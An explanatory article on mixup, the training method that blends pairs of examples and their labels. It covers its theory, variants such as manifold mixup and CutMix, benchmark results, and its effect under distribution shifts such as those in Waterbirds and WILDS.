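# Mixup: training on blended examples and labels, and its effect on out-of-distribution generalisation

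## Training on a fixed set of examples, and what changes when the data shift

Ordinary training gives a neural network real examples, each with its correct label. Mixup instead trains the network on weighted averages of two examples, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* and reported lower error with it on images, speech recordings and tabular data. Most of that evidence came from test data that resembled the training data, and it is harder to say whether the gain survives when the two differ.

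### The loss, and ordinary training

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For example, a classifier that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds might return (0.8, 0.2) for a photograph of a gull, meaning 80% waterbird and 20% landbird. The training label for that photograph is (1, 0), with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. A label in this form is called a one-hot label.

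Training needs a number for how far a prediction lies from its label. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is the label's weight on that class:

$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k$$

With a one-hot label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The gull's loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Suppose a sparrow gets 0.6 on landbird, for a loss of 0.51, and a duck gets only 0.1 on waterbird, for a loss of 2.30. The average loss is 1.01, and the duck, the one confident mistake, accounts for about three quarters of the total.

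The same formula works when a label spreads its weight over several classes. Against the soft label (0.7, 0.3), the prediction (0.8, 0.2) has a loss of 0.64. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, reached only when the prediction is also (0.7, 0.3). Soft labels therefore train a network to divide its probability between classes, rather than pushing it towards certainty as one-hot labels do.

Ideally one would minimise the expected loss over every photograph the classifier might ever meet. Nobody has that distribution. What one has is $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the standard procedure is to choose the function $f$ with the lowest average loss on them:

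$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way to train a classifier and the baseline for what follows. The name comes from statistics, where "risk" means expected loss.

### Memorisation, and the remedy of altered copies

ERM constrains a network only at the $n$ training points. A large network can satisfy all those constraints without learning anything useful, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and gave every photograph a random label, so there was no relationship between photographs and labels to learn. A network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, with the training settings unchanged. Its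 test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

Training loss therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that has memorised the answers. The team also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples that consist of $d$ numbers each. Why a perfect fit so often does no harm on real labels remains an open question. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits the random-label result and treats it as still unexplained.

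Memorisation can also damage calibration. Once a network classifies every training photograph correctly, it can lower its cross-entropy against one-hot labels only by pushing the probabilities it gives the correct labels closer to 1. A classifier is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the photographs to which it gives an 80% chance of showing a waterbird should show one. A network that is right 90% of the time but gives every answer a probability of 99% is accurate but badly calibrated.

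The older remedy for memorisation is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. For photographs, this means cropping differently, flipping left to right or changing the brightness, while keeping the label. For text, it means swapping in synonyms or deleting random words. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) counts such alterations as one of three families of augmentation, alongside methods that combine several examples and methods that train a generative model to produce new ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, random crops raised test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.31%, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it only to 86.03%. The network still fitted its training set perfectly in both cases.

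Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), gave the practice a general form. ERM treats the world as if it consisted of exactly $n$ points. They proposed to spread each point into a small cloud of probability, its vicinity, and to minimise the average loss over the clouds:

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x)$$

Here $P_{x_i}$ is the cloud around the $i$-th input, and every point in the cloud carries the label $y_i$. A cloud of zero width gives back ERM. A cloud of shifted and rotated copies gives data augmentation. If the cloud is random Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the function is linear, $w \cdot x + b$, and the loss is the squared error, one can do the integral by hand. The result for each example is

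$$(w \cdot x_i + b - y_i)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Training on noisy copies is therefore equivalent to training on the originals with a penalty on large weights, which statisticians already knew as ridge regression. More generally, altering the data can be equivalent to penalising the function.

The experiments behind the proposal were small. On a breast cancer dataset with ten training examples, a linear classifier with a cloud width fitted to each point had an error rate of 9.6%, against 11.1% for a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. With eighty examples the gap narrowed, to 3.7% against 4.0%.

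Choosing a good vicinity, the region around a training example from which new examples are drawn, requires knowledge of the data. For instance, a mirrored photo of a gull still shows a gull, but a 6 turned upside down is no longer a 6. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed mixup, objected that the suitable alterations differ for each kind of data, and that giving every altered copy the class of its original leaves out the space between classes. Mixup instead draws new examples from the lines between pairs of training examples and blends their labels in the same proportion.

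### When the test data come from somewhere else

Everything so far assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Accuracy on such examples is called in-distribution generalisation. To measure it, one holds out a random part of the data before training and tests the model on it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on data from a different distribution, such as data from another hospital, a later year or a different mix of people.

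*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes such changes using domains, which are known sources or conditions of the data. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$. The training data follow a mixture of domains, $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, and the test data follow a mixture with different weights, $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$.

In a subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. A group that made up 1% of the training set may make up half of the cases after deployment. Since nobody knows in advance which group that will be, researchers usually judge a model by the group on which it does worst.

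In a domain shift, none of the test domains appear in the training data. The WILDS dataset Camelyon17, for example, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. A network trained by ERM scored 93.2% on new images from the hospitals in its training set and 70.3% on images from a hospital not in that set.

This gap might exist simply because the new hospital's images are harder. Koh and colleagues raise this problem with the example of counting wheat heads in photographs of fields, where dense planting makes the task harder in some regions. For that dataset, they tested two models on the same countries. The model trained with some photographs from those countries scored 63.3%, and the model trained without them scored 49.6%. Because the test countries were the same, the 13.7-point difference reflects the shift and not the difficulty of the photographs.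 The Camelyon17 comparison lacks this control.

In label shift, the third kind, the frequencies of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives diagnosis as a natural example, because diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic changes how many people are ill but not what the illness looks like. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains that a classifier trained when the disease was rare will then underestimate the number of cases. For example, if a symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, a patient with the symptom has a 30% chance of being sick when 5% of patients are sick, and a 77% chance when 30% are. The symptom is as informative as before, so correcting for the new class frequencies fixes the prediction.

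The three kinds of shift overlap in practice. One satellite-image dataset in WILDS combines a domain shift with a subpopulation shift, because its test images come from years not seen in training and models are scored on the continent or region where they do worst.

### Birds on land and on water

Most photographs of ducks have water in them. A classifier can therefore do well on ducks by recognising water, until a duck walks across a lawn. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, 95% of each class onto its usual one. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, list the resulting training set by group:

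| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classifies the birds by background alone is correct on 4,555 of these 4,795 photographs, or 95%. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of the task.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the set with ERM. It fitted every training photograph, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new photographs, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, was 60.0%. The average weights the groups by their shares in the training data, so it estimates accuracy when those shares stay the same. The worst-group figure estimates accuracy under the worst possible subpopulation shift, in which every photograph comes from the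 group the model handles worst.

The team also raised the usual penalty on large weights ten-thousandfold, so that ERM could no longer fit all the training data. Average accuracy barely moved, at 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, because the rare groups contribute little to the average loss and the network stopped fitting them first. The same penalty gave 84.6% worst-group accuracy when combined with group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Restraining the network therefore doesn't fix a spurious correlation unless the training objective also gives the rare groups weight. Mixup also restrains the network, so it too needs to be tested on worst-group accuracy.

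### The datasets that recur

Studies of mixup under shift return to a small stock of test beds.

- Waterbirds, described above. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still tests on it, and also on a copy with corrected labels.
- Colored MNIST: handwritten digits in red or green, to sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9), with a colour that predicts the label in training and misleads in testing.
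- CelebA: celebrity faces, to sort by hair colour into blond and not blond. Gender is the spurious feature, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces belong to blond men.
- CivilComments: online comments, to sort into toxic and not toxic, with groups for comments that mention any of eight demographic identities.
- WILDS: ten datasets from real applications, with Camelyon17 and CivilComments among them.
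- Wild-Time: five time-stamped datasets from Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, including yearbook portraits, hospital records and news headlines. Models train on the past and face the future, at an average cost of 20% in performance.
- DomainBed: seven image datasets from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, each with several domains, of which the experimenter hides one for testing.

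Colored MNIST exists in more than one version. The original, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has two training sets, in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, and a test set in which it agrees 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%, and colour predicts the training labels better than the digits do. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in testing, where random guessing would score 50%. Yao and colleagues use a single training set in which colour and label agree 80% of the time, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

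ERM is also a strong baseline on these collections. On WILDS, three methods designed for distribution shift generally failed to beat it. The exception was CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on DomainBed, using the same search over settings for each, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best of them. The results depended heavily on how experimenters chose the settings. Choosing them by accuracy on the hidden domain uses the test answers, and many earlier papers did not describe how they chose theirs. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and outperformed every recent specialised method on the same benchmark. A gain for mixup over a carelessly tuned ERM model is therefore weak evidence that blending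 caused the improvement.

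## How mixup makes a new training example

Mixup needs only a few changes to ordinary training, and one parameter, the mixing strength α, controls how evenly it blends each pair.

### One training step

A network learns from small groups of examples called batches, often a hundred or so at a time. For each batch, the training program computes the average loss, works out how each weight in the network affects it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Mixup alters the batch before the network receives it and leaves the rest of this loop alone:

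1. Load a batch of inputs and their one-hot labels.
2. Copy the batch, shuffle the copy, and pair each example with whichever one now sits in the same position.
3. Draw the mixing coefficient λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the Beta(α, α) distribution.
4. Average the two inputs of each pair, and their two labels, with the same weights:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

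5. Run the network on the blended inputs, compute the cross-entropy against the blended labels, and update the weights.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed mixup in 2017, found that pairing examples within one shuffled batch worked as well as pairing them across two batches and needed less reading from disk. The whole batch usually shares one value of λ, and *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) reports that this performs the same as a separate λ for each example. The pairs and values of λ change every epoch, so the same blend almost never recurs. After training, the network classifies unblended inputs.

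Suppose each photograph has only four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A gull, labelled waterbird, is (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and a sparrow, labelled landbird, is (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5). With λ = 0.7, the first pixel of the blend is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the whole blend is (0.72, 0.68, 0.32, 0.22). Its label is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3).

Say the network gives this blend a 60% chance of being a waterbird and 40% of being a landbird. Its loss is −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4 = 0.63. One can reach the same number with two ordinary one-hot losses. Against the label "waterbird" the prediction has a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and against "landbird" it has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.36 + 0.27 = 0.63. This always works, because the label enters the cross-entropy formula only as a multiplier:

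$$\ell(p,\ \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j) = \lambda\,\ell(p, y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(p, y_j)$$

Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026), in *TreemapMix*, write the same identity for blends of any number of images. Both losses on the right use the same prediction $p$ for the blended input. The network therefore processes each blend only once, and mixup adds almost no computation to training.

The two labels pull one prediction in opposite directions and balance when the prediction equals the soft label, so the identity doesn't mean that mixup trains on the gull and the sparrow separately. By Bassam and colleagues' formula, the loss changes with the network's raw score for a class at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus the label's weight for that class. For the blend above, the rate for waterbird is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the update raises the waterbird score a little. The increases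 would stop when the predicted probability reached 0.7.

When two randomly paired examples share a class, their blend keeps an ordinary one-hot label. This happens for about one pair in ten when there are ten equally common classes, and for nearly two in three on Waterbirds, where 77% of the training photographs show landbirds.

Averaged over all pairs and all values of λ, mixup minimises

$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,j,\,\lambda}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),\ \tilde{y}\big)$$

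Here $i$ and $j$ are independent random draws from the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the blended input and label from step 4.

Mixup's training objective is a vicinal risk as defined by Chapelle and colleagues. The vicinity of each example is the set of line segments joining it to every other training example.

### What the mixing strength controls

The Beta(α, α) distribution is symmetric around one half, so on average each example of a pair gets equal weight whatever α is. What α changes is how far λ tends to lie from one half. Its variance is

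$$\text{Var}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{4(2\alpha+1)}$$

which is the two-image case of a formula that Bassam and colleagues derive for blends of several images. As α falls towards 0 the variance rises to 1/4, its maximum, and λ is almost always 0 or 1. Each "blend" is then one of the originals, and mixup turns back into ERM. As α grows the variance shrinks to zero, and every blend becomes an even average of two examples.

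| α | Var(λ) | Standard deviation | Blends at least 90% one example | Blends with λ from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.42 | 67% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.12 | under 0.01% | 90% |

At α = 0.2, two thirds of the blends are almost entirely one original example, with a faint trace of another. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), Tokozume and colleagues used this uniform distribution in a very similar method for sounds, which they developed at the same time as mixup.

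The best mixing strength, α, depends on the data and the network. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that α values from 0.1 to 0.4 beat ERM, and that large values led to underfitting, meaning that the network fit even the training data poorly. Verma and colleagues found the same on TinyImageNet, a smaller version, where accuracy was 55.5% with ERM, 56.5% with mixup at α = 0.2, 52.7% at α = 1 and 44.2% at α = 2. But on CIFAR-10, their accuracy with mixup stayed between 96.7% and 96.8% for every α from 0.5 to 2. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that a larger network would tolerate a larger α, but they had no theory that predicted the best value.

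### The first evidence

Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks with and without mixup on several kinds of data. They used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and α = 0.2 for the ImageNet rows below. For speech, they took 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 spoken commands, converted them to spectrograms, which are images showing how strong each frequency is over time, and blended those. The figures are the percentage of new examples each network got wrong.

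| Data and network | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| Speech commands, LeNet (α = 0.2) | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Speech commands, VGG-11 (α = 0.2) | 4.6 | 3.4 |

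With mixup, the smaller network made a quarter fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the gain over ERM was 0.2 points after 90 epochs, measured against another team's ERM result, and 1.5 points after 200 epochs. The extra epochs did not improve the ERM network, but the mixup network kept improving, presumably because it was still seeing new blends.

Mixup raised the error of LeNet, a small early network, from 10.3% to 10.8% at α = 0.1 and 11.3% at α = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' LeNet results contradict their claim that mixup outperforms ERM on this task. Harder examples do little to help a network that already struggles to fit the original ones.

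On six small tabular datasets, mixup never did worse than ERM, and on two of them it cut the error by about ten points, from 57.6% to 48.0% and from 56.6% to 46.3%. The baselines were weak, however. ERM got 21.3% of cases wrong on Iris, a set of 150 flowers that simple classifiers sort almost perfectly, so some of the gain may come from comparing mixup with badly trained ERM networks.

Mixup differed most from ERM in a test with wrong labels. The team replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and kept the test labels correct. With 80% random labels, the test error at the end of training was 73.9% for ERM and 30.9% for mixup at α = 32. ERM did worse because it had memorised the noise, reproducing more than 99% of the random labels. Mixup did not reproduce 85% of them, close to the 90% or so expected from a network that ignored them. A blend of two photographs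 with random labels has a soft label that follows no pattern, so the network would need to memorise it separately for every pair and every λ.

Part of that gap comes from training ERM for too long. ERM's lowest error during training was 36.5%, before it began to fit the noise, and mixup's was 25.3%. Dropout, an older method that switches off random parts of the network during training, ended at 35.1%, much closer to mixup than to ERM. Using dropout and mixup together gave the lowest final error, 24.8%. The α of 32 is far above the range that works on clean ImageNet data, so a user would need some idea of how noisy the labels are to choose α.

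### Which part of the recipe matters

Mixup both averages inputs and softens labels. Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation with PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time. They ran every version with two strengths of weight decay, because mixup worked better with the weaker one and ERM with the stronger one. The table gives test errors in per cent, showing the setting with the lowest error where they tried several for a method.

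| What training changes | Weak decay (0.0001) | Strong decay (0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Inputs and labels of random pairs (mixup) | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Inputs and labels, each example paired with a near neighbour | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Inputs only, random pairs | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Inputs only, random pairs within a class | 5.23 | 5.55 |
| Inputs only, near neighbours within a class | 5.45 | 5.52 |
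| Labels only (label smoothing) | 5.25 | 5.02 |
| Inputs averaged, labels smoothed separately | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| Gaussian noise added to inputs | 5.53 | 5.04 |

In the "inputs only" rows, each blend takes the one-hot label of the example with more weight. Label smoothing moves a little of the label's weight from the correct class to all the classes, regardless of the input. SMOTE, a 2002 method for creating extra examples of rare classes, averages inputs with their near neighbours in the same class.

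With each method at its better weight decay, blending only the inputs barely improved on ERM (5.17% test error against 5.18%), and label smoothing alone gained 0.16 points. Doing both without linking the label to the blend gained 0.20, while full mixup gained 0.94. Most of mixup's benefit on this task therefore depends on matching the label to how far the input has moved towards the other example. Pairing each example with one of its 200 nearest neighbours lost most of the gain, so the distance between paired examples also matters. Pairing examples within a class helped little here, although Yao and colleagues later built a method for shifted data partly on such pairs.

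The main reported improvement, from 5.6 to 4.2, came from using weak decay, the setting that suits mixup. When ERM uses the setting that works best for it, the gain shrinks from 1.29 points to 0.94. That is still large compared with the random variation between training runs. Verma and colleagues trained the same type of network five times per method and found a standard deviation of about 0.05 to 0.07 points. The differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points among the weaker methods in the table are much less certain, because they come from one network on one dataset.

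Later papers also found that mixup lowers test error compared with ordinary training (ERM). On CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues measured an error of 4.83% for ERM and 3.82% for mixup. On ImageNet, *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) reported 23.68% for ERM and 22.58% for mixup with a ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs, an improvement close to that in the original mixup paper.

### Mixing inside the network

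A pixel-by-pixel average of a gull and a sparrow looks like a double exposure and doesn't resemble any real object. The layers of a trained network turn pixels into more abstract features, whose average may be more meaningful. Hidden-layer mixup, which Verma and colleagues introduced as manifold mixup, blends these features instead of the pixels.

Split the network $f$ at layer $k$ into a lower part $g_k$, which turns the input into a list of features, and an upper part $f_k$, which turns those features into a prediction. For each batch, the method picks a layer at random from a chosen set $S$ and runs both examples of a pair through the network as far as that layer. There it blends the two lists of features and passes the blend through the rest of the network. The loss for the pair is

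$$\ell\big(f_k(\lambda g_k(x_i) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x_j)),\ \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j\big)$$

The labels blend exactly as before. Layer 0 stands for the raw input, so a set that contains only layer 0 gives ordinary mixup.

With PreAct ResNet-18, hidden-layer mixup reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 2.95%, compared with 3.82% for mixup and 4.83% for ERM. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 20.34%, 22.11% and 24.01%, respectively. Choosing the layer at random seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, choosing among the input and the first two layers gave 97.2% accuracy, while mixing only the input gave 96.7% and mixing only at layer 2 gave 95.2%, no better than ERM. Zhang and colleagues similarly found in their ablation that always mixing at one fixed hidden layer never matched their best result from mixing inputs.

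Blends of two different pairs of examples can land on the same point with different labels. In input mixup this conflict is permanent because the inputs are fixed, but in hidden-layer mixup the network can rearrange the features until the conflict disappears. Verma and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network can match every mixed label exactly if the hidden layer has at least $d-1$ features, where $d$ is the number of classes. In that solution, the examples of each class can vary in only $m-d+1$ directions, where $m$ is the number of features, so with ten classes and nine features each class collapses to a single point.

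Mixup flattened the features of each class in small networks trained on handwritten digits, and hidden-layer mixup flattened them more. The total spread of the features outside each class's main direction was 78.7 with ordinary training (ERM), 66.9 with mixup and 41.0 with hidden-layer mixup. On CIFAR-10, blocking updates to the layers below the mixing point raised the error from 2.95% to 4.33%. The block kept the network from rearranging its features in those layers in response to the blending.

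Another test used CIFAR-100 test photographs with distortions that were absent from training. On photographs rotated by up to 20 degrees, accuracy was 53.0% with ERM, 55.6% with mixup and 60.1% with hidden-layer mixup. Mixup beat ERM on all eight distortions. Hidden-layer mixup was the best method on seven, but was worse than ERM on the eighth, a strong zoom. These shifts are mild, since the photographs come from the same source and no background or colour misleads the network.

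Hidden-layer mixup has not outperformed ordinary mixup in every test. Yun and colleagues found almost equal error rates on ImageNet (22.50% for hidden-layer mixup and 22.58% for ordinary mixup). On CIFAR-100, with a larger network, hidden-layer mixup had a higher error rate (16.14% against 15.63%). They used α = 1 for hidden-layer mixup, whereas Verma and colleagues had used α = 2 on the CIFAR datasets.

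### Pasting instead of blending

CutMix, which Yun and colleagues proposed, combines two images by cutting a rectangle out of one and filling the hole with the same rectangle from the other. Every pixel then comes from a real photograph. The formula uses a mask $M$, a grid the size of the image with a 0 for each pixel inside the rectangle and a 1 for each pixel outside it:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1 - M) \odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

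The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The labels blend as in mixup, but λ is now the share of the image's area that comes from the first photograph. The method draws λ first, then places a rectangle at a random position in the image. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the area. With λ = 0.7 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is a square of about 123 pixels a side.

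Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and got an error of 21.40% with CutMix, 22.58% with mixup and 23.68% with ERM. These are the lowest errors each network reached during training, so they somewhat understate the error of every method.

CutMix also works better when it mixes the labels in proportion to the area each photograph covers. On CIFAR-100, its error was 14.47%, compared with 16.45% for ERM. The error was 15.89% when the combined image took only the label of the photograph with the larger area, and 15.17% when it took an even split of both labels regardless of area.

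Mixup also made networks worse at locating objects, which classification accuracy doesn't measure. Yun and colleagues tested how well each ImageNet network could locate the object in a photograph without being trained to do so. Mixup lowered the score from 46.3% to 45.8%, and CutMix raised it to 47.3%. When they adapted the networks to object detection, mixup lowered the score of one detector from 75.6 to 73.9, and CutMix raised it to 76.7. They argue that a blended photograph is ambiguous at every point, which leads the network to rely on a few small, distinctive parts of an object.

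Cao and colleagues sort later methods into descendants of mixup, which blend every feature of the input, and descendants of CutMix, which replace some parts of the input and leave the rest unchanged.

### Where mixup is in use now

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, includes both mixup and CutMix. As PyTorch's *How to use CutMix and MixUp* explains, they take batches rather than single images because they need more than one image to mix.

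In image classification, mixup is part of the usual recipe for training large networks. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list eight training recipes from timm, a widely used library of image models. All eight include mixup, and seven also include CutMix. New work often copies the settings as well as the method. *Masked Swingers* (2026) and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) choose at random between mixup with α = 0.8 and CutMix with α = 1 for each ImageNet batch. *ITNet* (2026) uses the same two values to train a new type of network. In applied work, the networks in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), which sort household and medical waste, train with mixup or CutMix on about half of their batches.

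*The Shape of Events* (2026) uses mixup and CutMix to train one large network and the smaller network that learns from it. It uses neither method for the older and smaller types of network in its main experiments.

Bassam and colleagues tested whether mixing training examples still helps. They trained four vision transformers, the type of network that now dominates image recognition, for 110 epochs on ImageNet. Every version used the same cropping, flipping and colour changes, and the versions with mixing trained only on blended examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

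| Network, smallest first | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Wee | 77.9 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| ViT-Little | 79.4 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| ViT-Medium | 79.8 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| ViT-Betwixt | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

Mixup lowered the smallest network's score by 1.7 points and raised the largest network's by 0.6. Longer training improved the results of mixing relative to training without it, as it had in 2017. After 320 epochs, mixup and CutMix together trailed by 0.6 points on ViT-Wee, down from 1.7, and had moved ahead on ViT-Little. The team did not tune the settings for each method, so a smaller α or fewer mixed batches might have avoided the losses on small networks. Even so, a standard mixup recipe can make a small or briefly trained model worse.

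Mixing is more natural for sound, because sounds do overlap. Two birds can sing at once, and the sum of two recordings is close to what a microphone would pick up. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a Google DeepMind model to identify animals by their calls. They mix up to five recordings with random weights and rescale the result to keep its loudness. They also change the label so that every species in the mix counts equally, whatever its weight, because a faint bird is as present as a loud one. *MetaPerch* (2026) describes a later model trained on the same kind of mixture. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about animal sounds and mixes recordings only for tasks that ask which animals are present.

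Perch 2.0 trains in two phases, and van Merriënboer and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the settings for each. In the first phase, the search tended to select mixtures of two to five recordings. In the second, where the model also learns from soft labels predicted by one of its own components, the search mostly selected no mixing.

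## Why mixing acts as a penalty on steep and curved predictions

For a linear model with squared error, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs is equivalent to penalising large weights. Two teams derived a similar result for mixup in 2020. Both rewrote the mixup loss as an ordinary training loss plus extra terms, which are large when the network's predictions change steeply or curve between training examples. The derivations also show how the strength of this smoothing effect depends on α.

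### Mixup as training on shrunken, noisy data

*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that the mixup objective counts every blend twice, because it averages over all ordered pairs. A blend of 70% gull and 30% sparrow appears as (gull, sparrow) with λ = 0.7 and as (sparrow, gull) with λ = 0.3. Dropping every case with λ below one half therefore leaves the average unchanged. Each remaining blend has a main example $x_i$, whose share $m$ is between 0.5 and 1, and a partner $x_j$, which is equally likely to be any training example.

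Now average all the blends that have the same main example. The partner averages out to the mean training input $\bar{x}$ and its label to the mean label $\bar{y}$. With $\bar{m}$ for the average of $m$, the average blend and its label are

$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar{m}(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{m}(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Any single blend differs from this average by a random amount, $\delta_i$ for the input and $\varepsilon_i$ for the label, and both have mean zero. The mixup loss is then

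$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\tilde{x}_i + \delta_i),\ \tilde{y}_i + \varepsilon_i)\big]$$

For any network and any loss, mixup is exactly equivalent to ERM on examples that have been moved towards the mean of the data, with random noise added to both inputs and labels.

At α = 1 the average share $\bar{m}$ is 0.75, so every input moves a quarter of the way towards the average image. Mixup also includes a form of label smoothing. With ten equally common classes, the label becomes 0.775 for the correct class and 0.025 for each of the others. At α = 0.2, $\bar{m}$ is about 0.90 and the correct class gets 0.91.

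Mixup's noise is stronger in directions where the training inputs vary more, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction and makes a photograph look grainy. At α = 1, the variance of mixup's noise in any direction is one twelfth of the variance of the training inputs in that direction, plus a smaller amount along the line from the example to the mean. The input noise and the label noise are also linked, so when the blend moves towards a sparrow, the label moves towards "landbird" by a matching amount.

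Linear regression with squared error shows how much this link matters. The error on a blend is the same blend of the two original errors, $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) r_j$. Squaring this and averaging over all pairs gives the formula in Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*:

$$R_{\text{mix}} = (1-2c)\,R_{\text{emp}} + 2c\,\bar{r}^2, \qquad c = \mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)] = \frac{\alpha}{2(2\alpha+1)}$$

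At α = 1 the mixup loss is two thirds of the ERM loss plus one third of $\bar{r}^2$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average error. The best ERM line with an intercept has an average error of zero, so it also minimises the mixup loss. Mixup doesn't change the solution because the labels of the blends lie exactly where a straight line would put them, whereas Gaussian noise would add a penalty on the weights.

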